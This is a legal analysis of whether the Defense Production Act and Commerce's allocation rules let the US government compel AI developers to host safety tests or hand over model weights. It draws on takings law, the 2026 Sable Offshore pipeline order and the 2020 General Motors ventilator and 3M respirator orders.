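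*xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency* (Hattingh, 2026) applies *Monsanto* to a California law that requires AI developers to publish summaries of their training data. xAI argued that the law was a "per se" taking, meaning an outright appropriation of property, or, alternatively, a regulatory taking. Courts assess regulatory takings by weighing the economic harm, the character of the government's action and the owner's reasonable expectations. Hattingh knows of no one who has won a per se claim over trade secrets, and observes that public disclosure destroys a secret instead of transferring it to a new owner.

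An order for weights would be a stronger case for a per se taking because the government would receive the property itself. The developer could also identify the particular file it had lost, which would avoid a weakness in xAI's takings claim. Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026) reports that in March 2026 a federal court found that claim unlikely to succeed as written because xAI had described its secrets too abstractly. The judge accepted that datasets could hypothetically be trade secrets. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that xAI appealed after the court refused to block the law.

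Hosted testing gives the developer a weaker claim because the weights stay secret, the government's use ends when the tests do, and payment at the normal rate probably covers most of the loss. The developer might claim more if testing displaced customers who would have paid a higher price, or if testers learned valuable details about how the model works.

### Why a claim for money may not stop delivery

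A developer that wanted to keep its weights would rather have a court block delivery than be paid afterward. *Monsanto* makes such an order difficult to obtain under the Fifth Amendment. The Supreme Court held that the lower court was wrong to stop EPA from using the data. The Constitution does not require payment in advance, and a court may not block a taking for public use that is "duly authorized by law" if the owner can sue the government for compensation later.

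Companies usually sue under the Tucker Act, which lets them bring constitutional claims for money against the federal government in the Court of Federal Claims. *Monsanto* holds that this remedy remains available unless Congress has withdrawn it, and that Congress does not withdraw it by saying nothing. Nothing in Title I of the Defense Production Act withdraws it. The developer may have to use any payment procedure the law provides before suing, and it has no claim if that procedure gives it just compensation.

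Arguing that the government wanted the weights for an improper purpose would probably not help. The Court reads "public use" broadly. It allowed EPA's use of the data even though Monsanto's competitors benefited most directly, and national defense is a much more conventional public use.

The developer could still try to block delivery by arguing that the order is not "duly authorized by law." If section 101 does not let the President compel a company to hand over something it has never sold, the rule in *Monsanto* does not protect the order. The Fifth Amendment would matter mainly in determining what the developer could recover if it lost that argument. Compensation would cover the lost value of its property but would not address its objections to how the government might use the model.

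## Allocation orders

A developer that has never sold its weights can refuse a rated order for them unless Commerce overrules it, so the government might try an allocation order, which does not depend on a sale. Under DPAS, a company cannot refuse an allocation order just because it does not supply the item. But Commerce must identify a supply problem before it allocates anything, which a rated order does not require. Allocation is therefore a plausible way to get computing capacity for government tests, a less certain way to make a developer run the tests, and a poor way to get model weights.

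### When Commerce may allocate

*Allocation Actions*, subpart F of DPAS in the Code of Federal Regulations, contains Commerce's rules on allocation. Under section 700.30, Commerce may allocate only if priority orders cannot secure enough of a material, service or facility for national defense, or if using them would cause a severe and prolonged disruption in supplies for normal economic activity. Commerce may not use allocation to ration goods at retail. It must spread the burden equitably among suppliers and may not make any company give up a disproportionate share of the civilian market.

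If a developer refused a rated order for its weights, officials could argue that priority orders had failed, since no other company has those weights. The developer could reply that one company's refusal to sell is not an insufficient supply, and that Commerce can direct a company to accept a rated order and should try that before deciding that priority orders are not enough. If Commerce thought section 101 did not let it give that direction, it would have to explain why the allocation clause in the same section gives it more power.

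Before it allocates, Commerce must also write a plan under section 700.31. The plan must include the usual written determination that the program promotes the national defense. Commerce must describe what made the allocation necessary, state the allocation's objective, and list what it will allocate and who will supply it. It must also specify the type of order, the percentage or quantity for each purpose, the effect on other orders, and the expected duration, and evaluate the impact on the civilian market. The rule does not require Commerce to publish the plan or consult the companies, so a developer might first learn of it when the order arrived.

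### The three types of order

Section 700.33 provides for three types of allocation order:

- A **set-aside** makes a company reserve materials, services or capacity for rated orders that the government expects to place. A cloud provider might have to keep 2,000 processors free for a month.
- A **directive** makes a company do something or refrain from doing it. Commerce could tell a company to cut production of an item, for example, or to divert a facility from one purpose to another.
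- An **allotment** sets the maximum quantity of something for a specific defense use. Commerce could limit how many processor-hours each testing program used.

A set-aside would not overcome a developer's refusal, because it only reserves capacity for later rated orders, and the developer could refuse those on the usual grounds. It would work better on a cloud provider that already rents processors to the public. Commerce would need a directive to make an unwilling developer run tests.

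Commerce also uses "directive" for an order under section 700.62, which it can use to overrule a company's refusal. This kind of directive does not need an allocation plan, so Commerce would probably try it first unless it doubted that it could make a company accept an order for something the company had never sold.

Under section 700.34, every allocation order must describe the required action, explain how it relates to rated and unrated orders, and give calendar dates for its start and end. An order sent directly to a company must also certify that it is for national defense use and carry the signature or name of an authorized Commerce official, so the Defense Department could not sign one, although it routinely places its own rated orders. Commerce can also bind a class of companies by publishing an order in the Federal Register.

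An allocation order's end date suits testing better than delivery of weights. A directive to run tests in March would require nothing of the developer after March 31. A directive to deliver weights could give the developer one day to send them, but the government would still have its copy afterward. If the end date also covered the government's use of the weights, officials would have to delete the copy or issue a new order.

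### Mandatory acceptance

Section 700.35 requires a company to "accept and comply with every allocation order received." The section gives relief only to a company that is "unable to comply fully." That company must immediately tell Commerce how far it can comply and why it cannot do more. If it gives this notice orally, it must confirm it in writing within one working day. It must then comply as far as possible until Commerce changes or cancels the order.

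A developer might qualify for relief from a directive to support classified tests if it had no security-cleared staff. Objecting to giving up its weights would not qualify it for relief, because it could comply by copying a file, but it could still ask Commerce for a hardship adjustment under section 700.80.

The company also may not charge higher prices or impose different terms than it did before receiving the order. That seems to let a developer keep its existing price and usage policy, unless the order changes them.

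The rules therefore leave a developer much less room to refuse an allocation order than a rated order. But Commerce's rules cannot give it more power than Congress did, so the outcome would depend on the meaning of "allocate" in section 101.

### "Upon such conditions"

Section 101(a) lets the President allocate "in such manner, upon such conditions, and to such extent" as he deems necessary or appropriate for national defense. Officials could read "upon such conditions" as a power to set the terms on which a developer supplies its model, and so to require, for example, that it come without a usage policy.

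In the clause, the conditions attach to an allocation, so the President can impose them only when allocating something. During a metal shortage, an official might allocate 500 tons of steel to a factory on condition that the factory use it to build trucks. That condition binds the buyer, but nothing in the clause prevents the official from also telling the steel mill when to ship. The phrase therefore probably lets Commerce change some of a supplier's terms, perhaps including usage restrictions, but only once it has validly allocated a service, and not every demand for a product is an allocation.

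The Office of Legal Counsel's *Preemptive Effect of Defense Production Act Order on State Law* (2026) interprets "allocate" broadly. The office, part of the Justice Department, gives legal advice that federal agencies normally follow. In advising the Energy Department on an oil pipeline, it rejected the argument that the President can only distribute resources that already exist. The allocation clause covers services, which the Act defines to include efforts needed to develop or produce an industrial resource. The office reasoned that the President can therefore allocate productive capacity and, because he decides the manner and extent of allocation, can compel production.

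On that reasoning, Commerce could direct a developer to run its model for government testers, and perhaps to train a new one. But the reasoning relies heavily on the word "services," which Congress added to the clause only in 1991. The notes to the U.S. Code's *Priority in contracts and orders* show that the clause previously covered only "materials and facilities." The late addition weakens the office's historical argument, which compares the Act with the World War II statutes that Congress used as a model, but not the argument from the present text.

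The office cited its own 1982 advice that the President could use the clause to make pipelines and marine terminals perform oil transport contracts. It also cited *Johnson v. Tyson Foods* (2022), in which a federal court in Texas held that the allocation power let the President require meat plants to stay open during the COVID-19 pandemic. In both examples, the companies would do the kind of work they already did, so neither shows that the President can allocate a service a company has never offered.

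### Whether every allocation requires scarcity

Summaries of section 101(b) differ on which powers it limits. Baker describes it as a limit on the allocation power. In a 2021 memo on the Colonial Pipeline cyberattack, the Office of Legal Counsel wrote more generally that it limits the powers in section 101. A reader could take either description to mean that the President must always find scarcity before allocating anything.

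Section 101(b) applies to both priorities and allocations, but only when the President uses them to control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market. The history in the U.S. Code supports this reading. In 1953 Congress kept both powers for defense production but generally ended their use in the civilian market, except in shortages that would otherwise cause significant dislocation and hardship.

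The President would therefore not need to find scarcity under section 101(b) before ordering one developer to provide testing access or model weights. Commerce's rule is stricter, because section 700.30 requires a supply problem for every allocation, but Commerce could amend that rule without Congress.

When section 101(b) applies, section 700.32 requires the Secretary of Commerce or a designee to find in writing that the material meets the conditions on scarcity and civilian hardship. The finding goes to the President through his national security and homeland security advisers, and he must approve it before Commerce acts.

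Telling every large cloud provider which AI companies could rent processors, and how many, would probably control general distribution, while reserving 2% of one provider's processors would not. The government might argue that it needed no finding even for the broader order, because section 101(b) mentions only a "material" and rented computing is more naturally a service. But in March 2020, President Trump made a finding under section 101(b) for medical resources and then let the health secretary control the distribution of "such materials (including applicable services)," which suggests that his administration did not sharply distinguish materials from services.

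### Computing capacity and tests

Computing capacity fits allocation well because a processor running a government test cannot serve another customer at the same time. Suppose a cloud provider has 100,000 suitable processors, all busy, and an agency needs 2,000 for 30 days. The test would take 1.44 million processor-hours from other customers.

One such test would not justify an allocation if the agency could rent the processors or get them with a rated order. Commerce would have a better case for an allocation if several agencies needed capacity and their rated orders kept displacing the same hospitals and banks. Commerce could then order several providers to set aside capacity in proportion to their size, which would spread the burden equitably.

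Baker suggests that the government might similarly allocate capacity for making general-purpose chips as companies turn to more specialized ones. But he considers allocation an extraordinary tool, better suited to an emergency such as a war or another country's decisive breakthrough in AI.

A directive to run tests is less certain to succeed, but it could get the government testing that a rated order might not. Commerce's rules let it divert services and facilities, so it could divert some of the processors and staff time that a developer uses for its own research. The government's best reason to use allocation for an unreleased model is that the developer could not object under subpart F that it had never sold access to the model.

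Commerce would still have to show that supply is insufficient. It could argue that only the developer can provide tests of its own unreleased model. The developer could answer that CAISI already tests other companies' models under voluntary agreements, so there is no shortage of testing. Which argument is stronger depends on the program. The government can test other models to learn whether AI models in general can help hackers, but the military would need tests of a particular model to learn whether that model is safe to buy.

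### Why weights are a poor fit

Allocating something normally means dividing a limited supply among competing uses. Sending the government a copy of a model's weights doesn't do this, because the developer keeps the original and no customer gets less. Economists call goods that can be shared this way nonrival.

The planning rule presents the same difficulty. Commerce must specify the "percentages or quantity of capacity or output" that it will allocate for each purpose. That makes sense for 1.44 million processor-hours or 500 tons of steel, but hardly for a copy of a file. One part of the rules favors the government, since a developer that delivers a copy gives up no share of the civilian market.

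Officials could argue that copies of the weights are scarce, even though they are easy to make, because people ordinarily call something scarce when nobody can buy it. Only one company has the weights, it gives them to no one, and the government cannot get them elsewhere.

But the owner creates this kind of scarcity by choice. If that choice counted as insufficient supply, Commerce could answer almost any refusal of a rated order with an allocation order, and the exceptions in section 700.13 would protect hardly anyone. If, as the government might argue, Commerce can override those exceptions anyway, it should use that override and defend it under the acceptance clause rather than call a refusal a shortage.

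The developer could also argue from the structure of the original Act. In 1950 Congress put the power to requisition property in a separate title from the power to allocate it, which suggests that allocation did not include taking property for the government. A permanent, unrestricted copy of the weights resembles a requisition, which the Act no longer authorizes, more than an allocation. The comparison is imperfect because the developer keeps its own copy, but a court that rejected a rated order for weights would probably reject an allocation order for them too.

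### From Korean War metals to pandemic masks

The government has used allocation rarely, and mainly for physical goods in short supply. The largest program under the Act was the Controlled Materials Plan, which began in July 1951, during the Korean War, and ended in mid-1953. Each quarter, officials divided the expected supply of steel, copper and aluminum among government programs, and the agencies running them passed shares on to their contractors.

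The government later used the separate energy power in section 101(c) to direct energy sales during the California energy crisis of 2000 and 2001, according to Baker.

FEMA used the allocation power in April 2020, a case the Institute for Law & AI overlooked. FEMA issued a temporary rule that barred companies from exporting, without its approval, five kinds of protective equipment, including N95 respirators, surgical masks and medical gloves. Customs officers held shipments while FEMA decided whether to keep the goods in the United States, buy them with a rated order, or let them leave. FEMA exempted some manufacturers that had exported continuously since January 2020 and sold at least 80% of their output at home. President Trump had already found that protective equipment met the test in section 101(b). The rule came during the administration's dispute with 3M over exports of respirators.

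FEMA's rule and Commerce's August 2026 order on battery and tungsten scrap both controlled where existing goods could go, but neither made a company supply a product it had kept for itself. They would be better precedents for stopping a developer from sending chips or weights abroad than for ordering it to give the weights to the government.

### The 2026 order to Sable Offshore

On March 13, 2026, Energy Secretary Chris Wright used sections 101(a) and 101(c) to direct the operations of a named company. The Department of Energy's *Pipeline Capacity Prioritization and Allocation Order* (2026) required Sable Offshore, an oil company, to immediately begin moving oil through a California pipeline system whose onshore line had been closed since a 2015 spill.

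He directed Sable to perform its current and future contracts for pipeline service, and to accept new ones as long as the pipeline had room. He also directed Sable's customers to prefer the pipeline to trucks, ships and other pipelines. Sable must report its volumes every month. The order has no end date and lasts until the conditions that prompted it ease or the department directs otherwise. Commerce could not issue an open-ended allocation order to an AI developer, because its rules require an end date.

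Sable restarted the pipeline the next day, according to California's complaint, as summarized in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *State of California v. Wright* (2026). By mid-May, the Justice Department (2026) put the flow at about 30,000 barrels a day.

The order is a weak precedent for compelling an unwilling company because Sable had asked for it. In December 2025, Sable's lawyers asked the Energy Department to order the company to operate the oilfield and pipeline. Sable wanted to get past California regulators, who had not approved the restart. After Wright issued the order, Sable asked a federal court to declare that the company no longer had to comply with state law (Roosevelt Institute, 2026).

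California argued that the order went beyond what the Act and the Energy Department's regulations allow. On August 19, Judge Stephen Wilson refused to block the restart. He wrote that the Act gives the President "substantial discretionary power to compel private industry, allocate resources, and incentivize domestic production," as quoted by Bud's Offshore Energy, an industry blog. He held that the order overrides state laws that conflict with Sable's ability to run the onshore pipeline, according to the Oil & Gas Journal's *Federal judge allows Sable Offshore to continue California pipeline operations*.

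That holding could help the government if an AI developer cited a state privacy law to justify not complying with an order. But it does not decide whether the government can make a company provide something it wants to withhold. California appealed to the Ninth Circuit, where the federal government's brief was due on October 16. *Feds Gain Ground In Energy Permit Turf War With States* (Goldberg, 2026) reported that legal experts could not recall any federal appeals court ruling on whether the Act overrides state regulation of energy projects.

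Even if the government wins the appeal, the ruling might not apply to AI, because the order also relied on section 101(c), which covers only energy. The other major energy actions of 2026, President Trump's determinations of April 20, are even less relevant. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Trump's DPA Play*, they concerned section 303, under which the government supports production through purchases and other financial help.

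Judge Dolly Gee, in the same federal district, took a narrower view of the order to Sable. On July 14, she dismissed Sable's suit against Santa Barbara County over pipeline permits but allowed the company to refile. She found that Sable had given no evidence of existing contracts or orders that the government's prioritized ones would take precedence over. She read the Act as letting the President require performance of some contracts "in preference to other contracts," and thought Sable was probably wrong to argue that no other contracts were necessary.

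Judge Gee did not decide whether the Act overrides local permits, and Goldberg quotes a law professor who is not certain that Gee's ruling conflicts with Judge Wilson's. But Gee's reading would make an order for weights harder to justify as a priority order, because copying a file would rarely delay work for anyone else.

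## The COVID-19 orders to General Motors and 3M

In the spring of 2020, President Trump invoked the Defense Production Act against two companies within a week. He told his health secretary to make General Motors accept orders for ventilators, and he told his homeland security secretary to acquire N95 masks from 3M.

The General Motors order matters more to the dispute over section 101 than the 3M order does, because General Motors did not ordinarily make medical equipment. If the President could compel a carmaker to build ventilators, he could presumably compel an AI developer to supply weights it had never sold. 3M already made respirators, so the order it received looks more like a demand for priority use of a released model.

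### General Motors and Ventec before the order

General Motors began working on ventilators without an order. On March 17 and 18, StopTheSpread.org, a group that coordinated private help during the pandemic, arranged calls between General Motors and Ventec Life Systems, a ventilator maker in Washington State. On March 20, the companies announced in General Motors' *Joint Statement on Collaboration to Increase Ventilator Production* (2020) that Ventec would use General Motors' logistics, purchasing and manufacturing skills to build more of its ventilators. General Motors did not yet promise to build any itself.

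General Motors made that promise a week later, on the day of Trump's order. In General Motors' *Ventec Life Systems and GM Partner to Mass Produce Critical Care Ventilators* (2020), the companies announced that General Motors would build Ventec's ventilators at its plant in Kokomo, Indiana. They were already setting up the tooling, and their suppliers had worked out how to source more than 700 parts for up to 200,000 ventilators. The companies expected to deliver the first ventilators in April and eventually make more than 10,000 a month, "depending on the needs of the federal government." General Motors would contribute its resources at cost and put about 1,000 people to work.

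Ventec owned the ventilator design. Its main product, VOCSN, combined a ventilator with four other breathing devices, and the Food and Drug Administration had cleared it in 2017. The trade publication Aerospace Manufacturing and Design described General Motors as effectively a contract manufacturer for Ventec. General Motors sent engineers to Seattle to study the machine, then retooled the Kokomo plant, which made electronic components.

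General Motors also announced that it would make surgical masks at a plant in Michigan, starting the next week and reaching 50,000 a day within two weeks. Its employees had planned the project in about 48 hours. The company was taking up two products outside its usual business at once, but Trump's order did not cover the masks.

### What Trump directed on March 27

In the White House's *Memorandum on an Order Under the Defense Production Act of 1950* (March 27, 2020), Trump told Alex Azar, the Secretary of Health and Human Services (HHS), to require General Motors to "accept, perform, and prioritize" contracts or orders for ventilators. He left the number to Azar and set no price, delivery date or ventilator model. The memorandum was an instruction to Azar, not a rated order, so General Motors had no contract to accept until HHS sent one.

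The word "accept" is the best evidence for the broad reading, because it suggests that Trump thought section 101 let him impose a new contract on a company for something it did not ordinarily make. A President's view carries more weight than the similar view on FEMA's website. But the wording also fits the narrow reading. Trump told Azar to use "any and all authority available under the Act," consistently with applicable law, and that would not include making a carmaker build ventilators if the Act gave the government no such power.

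Trump also cited his earlier finding under section 101(b) that medical resources were scarce. An order to one company probably did not need that finding, but a judge reviewing the General Motors order would have seen both it and a declared national emergency. An order to an AI developer might well be issued without a declared emergency or a scarcity finding.

In the White House's *Statement on Signing a Memorandum on an Order* (2020), Trump called the negotiations with General Motors "productive" but complained that the usual give-and-take of contracting was too slow and that "GM was wasting time." He did not accuse the company of refusing to make ventilators. Bloomberg Law's *Trump Orders GM to Make Ventilators Under Defense Production Law* (2020) reported that General Motors was within weeks of starting production when the order came. According to Michigan Public (2020), the company had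 indicated that it would mass-produce ventilators whether or not the government required it to.

### The contract and its results

HHS announced a contract on April 8, twelve days after the memorandum. The House Energy and Commerce Committee's *COVID-19* (2020) lists it as $489.4 million for 30,000 ventilators, with 6,132 due to the national stockpile by June 1 and the rest by the end of August. It was the first ventilator contract that HHS announced under the Act.

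That is about $16,300 per ventilator. A November 2020 GAO review of the Act's use in the pandemic lists the contract at $476.1 million, or about $15,900 per ventilator, and dates it May 4, though GAO could not verify every date on its list. On the day HHS announced the General Motors contract, it also announced one with Philips, an established ventilator manufacturer, for 43,000 ventilators at $646.7 million, or about $15,000 each. The machines were not identical, and the contracts also covered accessories, but HHS evidently paid General Motors roughly what it paid Philips per ventilator.

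The priority rating probably helped General Motors more than it constrained the company. Ventilators were on back order around the world, and the rating extended to the hundreds of parts that General Motors needed from suppliers with other customers. The Hill's *GM to produce 30,000 ventilators under $500M Defense Production Act contract* reports that Azar gave this as a reason for the rating. He also wanted the ventilators to go through the national stockpile to the places that needed them most. Six established ventilator makers, including General Electric, Medtronic and Philips, did not need to be forced to make ventilators, but on April 2 Trump had told Azar to use the Act to help them get materials.

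General Motors began mass production of the V+Pro, a Ventec critical care ventilator, on April 14, six days after HHS announced the contract. It met the deadline by delivering the 30,000th ventilator on August 31 (General Motors 2020). The company says the work took 154 days, so it counted from the end of March rather than from the contract announcement (General Motors 2020). With the last shipment, it handed control of the Kokomo ventilator operation to Ventec.

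It is hard to tell how much the memorandum sped up production. Tooling was under way before Trump signed it, but the companies could not have filled a federal order without a federal contract. The memorandum may have hurried HHS as much as General Motors.

### Whether this was a compelled new product

General Motors had already volunteered to build ventilators when the President ordered the carmaker to accept contracts for them, and it built 30,000. A supporter of the broad reading could accurately cite the order and the number built without mentioning that the company had volunteered.

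The DPAS exception for items a company does not supply is optional, so if the company accepts the order, nobody has to decide whether the government could have overruled a rejection. General Motors never raised the exception, and HHS never had to respond to it. In a statement on the day HHS announced the contract, the company said it was "proud" to contribute and dedicated to working with the administration (General Motors, 2020).

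The order can even fit the narrow reading. By March 27, General Motors had publicly offered to build ventilators, chosen which model to build and begun preparing the factory, so it could hardly object that ventilators were not its business. The technical problem is that the exception depends on what a company supplies, and General Motors had not yet supplied any ventilators. A developer that has announced an AI model but not released it would be in a similar position.

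The ventilator was new to General Motors but not to Ventec, which already had the design and experience making such machines. General Motors supplied factory space, workers and purchasing power. A closer AI parallel would be an order requiring a cloud company with spare processors to run another developer's model, with that developer's agreement. Such an order would give the government more computing capacity, but it would not show that the government could make the developer hand over the model.

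Ventec shared its ventilator design willingly because it wanted General Motors' help. If it had refused, HHS could still have ordered General Motors to build ventilators, but General Motors would have had no proven machine to build. HHS would then have had to decide whether section 101 let it order Ventec to give its drawings to a manufacturer. A dispute over that order would have been a real precedent for compelling delivery of model weights.

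The government did not need to compel Ford to make ventilators. Ford partnered with General Electric, which already made them, and HHS placed a rated contract with General Electric. GAO found that the two partnerships between carmakers and ventilator manufacturers were to supply nearly 80,000 ventilators, about 44% of those that HHS first ordered under rated contracts. It also noted that the carmakers had excess capacity at the time.

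Baker concludes that the government seems to have settled the question of unfamiliar products case by case during the pandemic. Besides the two carmakers, he cites Merck, which made Johnson & Johnson's vaccine under a license. In each of his examples, a company that knew how to make the product agreed to work with one that had the capacity.

The General Motors order therefore shows that a President was willing to claim the power to compel a company to make unfamiliar products, but not that he could have used that power against a company that refused.

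### The order to 3M

3M did not need a partner to make respirators. It had been increasing production since January and had doubled its worldwide output to a rate of 1.1 billion a year, including 35 million N95 respirators a month in the United States.

3M was also already selling N95 masks to the federal government. ProPublica's list of pandemic contracts includes an HHS purchase of the masks that took effect on March 21, at a fixed price negotiated after open competition. GAO's list of rated contracts includes one between HHS and 3M for $172.9 million, dated March 26, which is probably the same purchase. If the contract was rated from the start, 3M had accepted a rated order a week before Trump invoked the Act against it.

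On April 2, Trump signed the second order, the White House's *Memorandum on an Order Under the Defense Production Act of 1950* (2020). He told the Secretary of Homeland Security to "acquire", through FEMA, as many N95 respirators as FEMA's administrator thought appropriate from "any appropriate subsidiary or affiliate of 3M Company." He again set no number, price or date. That night he tweeted, "We hit 3M hard today," according to Brennan (2020), *3M questions Trump order to halt respirator exports*.

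The memorandum does not use the words "accept, perform, and prioritize" that Trump had applied to General Motors, but 3M understood it as an order to put FEMA first. The reference to subsidiaries and affiliates may have been aimed at 3M's factories abroad. An American order alone would have been of limited use there because foreign governments could block exports. 3M had just obtained the Chinese approval it needed to ship 10 million respirators to the United States.

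FEMA later placed six rated orders with 3M under a standing contract. GAO dates the first to April 15 and the last to August 29. The orders ranged from $3.5 million to $49.5 million and totaled $104.3 million.

### The dispute over exports

The administration had also asked 3M to stop exporting respirators made in the United States to Canada and Latin America. In its April 3 response, 3M (2020) accepted that FEMA's orders came first and welcomed the Act as a framework for expanding its work. But it objected to ending exports because health workers in those countries depended on its respirators, and because other governments would probably retaliate by withholding their own, which could leave the United States with fewer.

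The export demand was only a request, so 3M was not defying an order. IndustryWeek's *3M Resists White House Request to Stop Mask Exports* pointed out that the President had not explicitly used the Act to tell 3M to stop exporting. He dealt with exports the next day in a separate memorandum, the White House's *Allocating Certain Scarce or Threatened Health and Medical Resources to Domestic Use*, which relied on the allocation power and led to FEMA's export rule. The memorandum's stated policy was to stop "domestic brokers, distributors, and other intermediaries" from sending protective equipment overseas, and it did not list manufacturers such as 3M.

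The separate memorandum made legal sense because a priority rating does not control where a company sells what is left after it fills the government's orders.

FEMA could have ended the exports indirectly by ordering everything 3M made in the United States. Trump had let the agency decide how many respirators to order, and state and local requests far exceeded the domestic supply. The order would not have been very expensive, since GAO's totals for all rated respirator contracts imply a price of about 70 cents per respirator, or about $25 million a month for 35 million respirators. But FEMA would have had to supply every American hospital that bought from 3M directly, and the risk of retaliation would have remained.

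The two sides settled on April 6. 3M agreed to import 166.5 million respirators over three months, mainly from its factory in China, and to continue supplying Canada and Latin America (3M, 2020). That was an average of 55.5 million a month, well over 3M's American output at the time. The administration agreed to help remove export and regulatory restrictions that stood in the way. Trump announced that "the 3M saga ends very happily," according to Law360's *Trump Unveils Deal With 3M To End Mask Production 'Saga'* (2020).

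FEMA's rated orders began nine days after the settlement and seem to have carried out this agreement rather than forced it. In September, a FEMA official told GAO that 3M and any other suppliers had delivered 166.5 million of the respirators FEMA had ordered, the same number as in the April plan. All six FEMA orders on GAO's list were with 3M. If those six orders paid for the 166.5 million respirators, the price was about 63 cents each. 3M maintained throughout that it had not raised its prices.

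The government paid 3M to build new production lines. GAO lists two awards for that purpose, $76 million in April and $126 million in May. According to the Department of Defense's *DOD Awards $126 Million Contract to 3M, Increasing Production of N95 Masks*, the larger award was for 26 million more masks a month from October. 3M (2020) expected the two contracts together to add 39 million masks a month, and a further investment already under way to add 22 million. The law firm Cleary Gottlieb advised clients in 2020 that the Act, whatever its theoretical limits, had worked in practice much more through incentives than through compulsion.

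### What the 3M case adds

On the basic question of what section 101 covers, the case adds little, because respirators were an existing product under either reading.

The 3M case is mainly useful as an example of a company that accepted priority orders while resisting a different demand made at the same time. An AI developer could likewise agree to serve the Defense Department first but refuse to hand over a copy of its model. The government's request about exports resembles a request for weights because both go beyond buying more of what the company sells. But 3M's success is not evidence of what the law allows, because the administration bargained with the company instead of issuing an export order that 3M could have challenged.

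FEMA could have displaced 3M's exports by ordering enough respirators, because a respirator shipped to FEMA could not also go to Canada. An agency could similarly order so much processor time for hosted testing that a developer had to cut off other customers, although DPAS bars an agency from ordering more than it needs. An order for model weights would not have this effect, because a developer can deliver a copy and still serve its other customers.

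### Comparison with testing and weights

The two cases compare with the possible demands on an AI developer as follows:

| | General Motors | 3M | Hosted testing | Weight delivery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing product | Ventec's product, new to General Motors | Yes | Yes for a released model, disputed for an unreleased one | Sometimes for a sealed copy, rarely for an unrestricted one |
| Consent | Volunteered before the order | Accepted priority, objected to ending exports | Several developers already allow it | Likely to be refused for secret weights |
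| Payment | About $16,300 per ventilator | About 63 cents per respirator from FEMA | Usage rates give a starting point | No market price for an unrestricted copy |
| Secrecy | Government received finished machines | Government received finished masks | Weights stay with the developer | Government receives the secret itself |
| Court ruling on the order | None | None | None | None |

3M is the better precedent for hosted testing of a released model because the product exists, its price is known, and the company objects to something else. An agency could also follow FEMA's apparent approach with 3M by negotiating the scope of the tests before placing rated orders.

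The General Motors order more closely resembles hosted testing of an unreleased model, particularly one the developer is about to launch. But the most important fact in that case was that General Motors had offered to do the work, and a developer that has never agreed to outside tests would not have done so.

Neither order is much help to an agency that wants weights, mainly because Trump did not require the companies to hand over secrets. A hospital that receives a ventilator can use it and perhaps take it apart, but it does not get Ventec's design files or the right to manufacture copies. Someone who receives unrestricted weights can copy and modify the model. The equivalent in 2020 would have been an order for 3M's manufacturing process or Ventec's drawings.

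Companies voluntarily shared designs during the pandemic. Ventec gave General Motors what it needed under their partnership, and Johnson & Johnson licensed its vaccine to Merck. On March 30, 2020, Medtronic announced that it would share the plans and specifications of one of its simpler ventilators with other manufacturers, which is the nearest pandemic equivalent to a developer publishing its weights. A developer could argue from these examples that rated orders are a way to obtain goods, and that companies share designs by agreement. The government could fairly answer that it had no reason to compel companies that were already cooperating.

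Payment was also easier in 2020 than it would be for weights. HHS could compare the General Motors price with what Philips charged, and FEMA was buying an ordinary commercial product. On the day of the General Motors memorandum, Trump also signed a relief law that provided $127 billion for the emergency medical response, including ventilators.

### What an uncontested order can establish

General Motors wanted to build ventilators and 3M wanted to sell respirators, so no court had a dispute to decide, and neither order produced binding precedent. The companies' compliance without objection shows how officials used the power, but not that the law gave it to them. Writing a year later, Baker found surprisingly little litigation over the Act outside foreign investment review, with most of the leading cases dating from the 1950s.

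The government can still use an uncontested order as evidence of past practice. In the 2026 tariff case, the fact that no earlier President had used the statute for tariffs counted against the administration. If a developer made the same argument about section 101, the government could credibly reply that in 2020 a President ordered a company to accept contracts for a product it did not ordinarily make.

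It would be a weak answer, though. GAO (2025) counted more than 2.5 million priority ratings by selected agencies from fiscal year 2018 through 2024. One order to a willing company during a pandemic does not establish a settled practice of compelling unwilling companies.

The government might add that Congress knew about the General Motors order and seemed content with it. In 2021 Congress provided $10 billion for using the Act against the pandemic, according to the Congressional Research Service, and some members had complained that Trump was too slow to invoke it. Congress has also renewed the Act since. But members who wanted more ventilators did not have to decide what would happen if a manufacturer refused to make them. The September 2026 renewal only changed the expiry date, which is weak evidence that Congress approved of forcing companies to make new products.

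HHS did not act on a long-considered interpretation of its powers. It told GAO about 20 contracting officers, only three of whom had used Title I before the pandemic, and it had given no formal training in using it. In November 2020, HHS was still planning to finalize its own priorities rules for health resources. Commerce, whose rules would govern an order to an AI developer, did not place the General Motors order.

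The paperwork also makes it hard to tell whether a company was compelled or agreed. HHS (2020) published a ventilator contract with Vyaire, another established manufacturer. It uses a standard purchasing form, with the box for rated orders marked and the letters "DO" beside it. The mark would look the same whether the company had asked for the rating to help it get parts or had accepted it under protest. Many ratings are also hard to find. GAO found that the federal procurement database identified the rating for only four of the 25 rated medical contracts it examined. The government may therefore have compelled delivery of an unfamiliar product at some other time without leaving an obvious record, but a court could hardly rely on a precedent that nobody can identify.

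The orders show that, if a company cooperates, an agency can in practice negotiate a price under a rated order, help the company get supplies and receive a large quantity of an unfamiliar product on time. A developer willing to host tests could expect the process to work in much the same way.

Accepting an order also makes later orders harder to refuse. After August 2020, General Motors could no longer have said that it had never supplied a ventilator. A developer that accepted one small rated order for tests, because contesting it was not worth the effort, would likewise have a weaker case for refusing the next one.

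## Refusal, penalties and court review

Suppose the Defense Department sends a developer a rated order for an unrestricted copy of an unreleased model's weights, and the developer objects. The developer can lawfully refuse at first, because DPAS lets companies reject orders for things they do not supply. If Commerce overrules the refusal, the developer must deliver the weights, persuade a court to step in, or risk prosecution.

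### Answering the order

If a DO order arrived on Monday, December 7, 2026, the recipient would have 15 working days to answer it, until December 29 if Christmas Day is the only holiday counted. For a DX order, the recipient would have 10 working days, until December 21. These dates are based on the text that CustomsMobile checked in May 2025, before the July 2026 change recorded in the Code of Federal Regulations.

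The Federal Register's *Revisions to Defense Priorities and Allocations System Regulations* (2014) includes the minimum response time of 6 or 12 hours for emergency preparedness orders. The revisions also extended rated orders to homeland security and critical infrastructure. The response time includes hours outside the working day, so an order that arrived at 10 p.m. could require an answer by 4 a.m.

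The agency can set a short time limit only if it needs fast action, and it must state the limit in the order. An attack that used an AI model to shut down part of the power grid might justify a six-hour limit on an order to test that model, but a general wish to study future risks would not. If the developer needs a cloud provider's help to fill the order, it must give the provider the same time limit.

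In its written reasons, the developer could say that it does not supply weights. It could also object that the delivery date is too early, because DPAS bars agencies from using a rated order to get something sooner than they need it.

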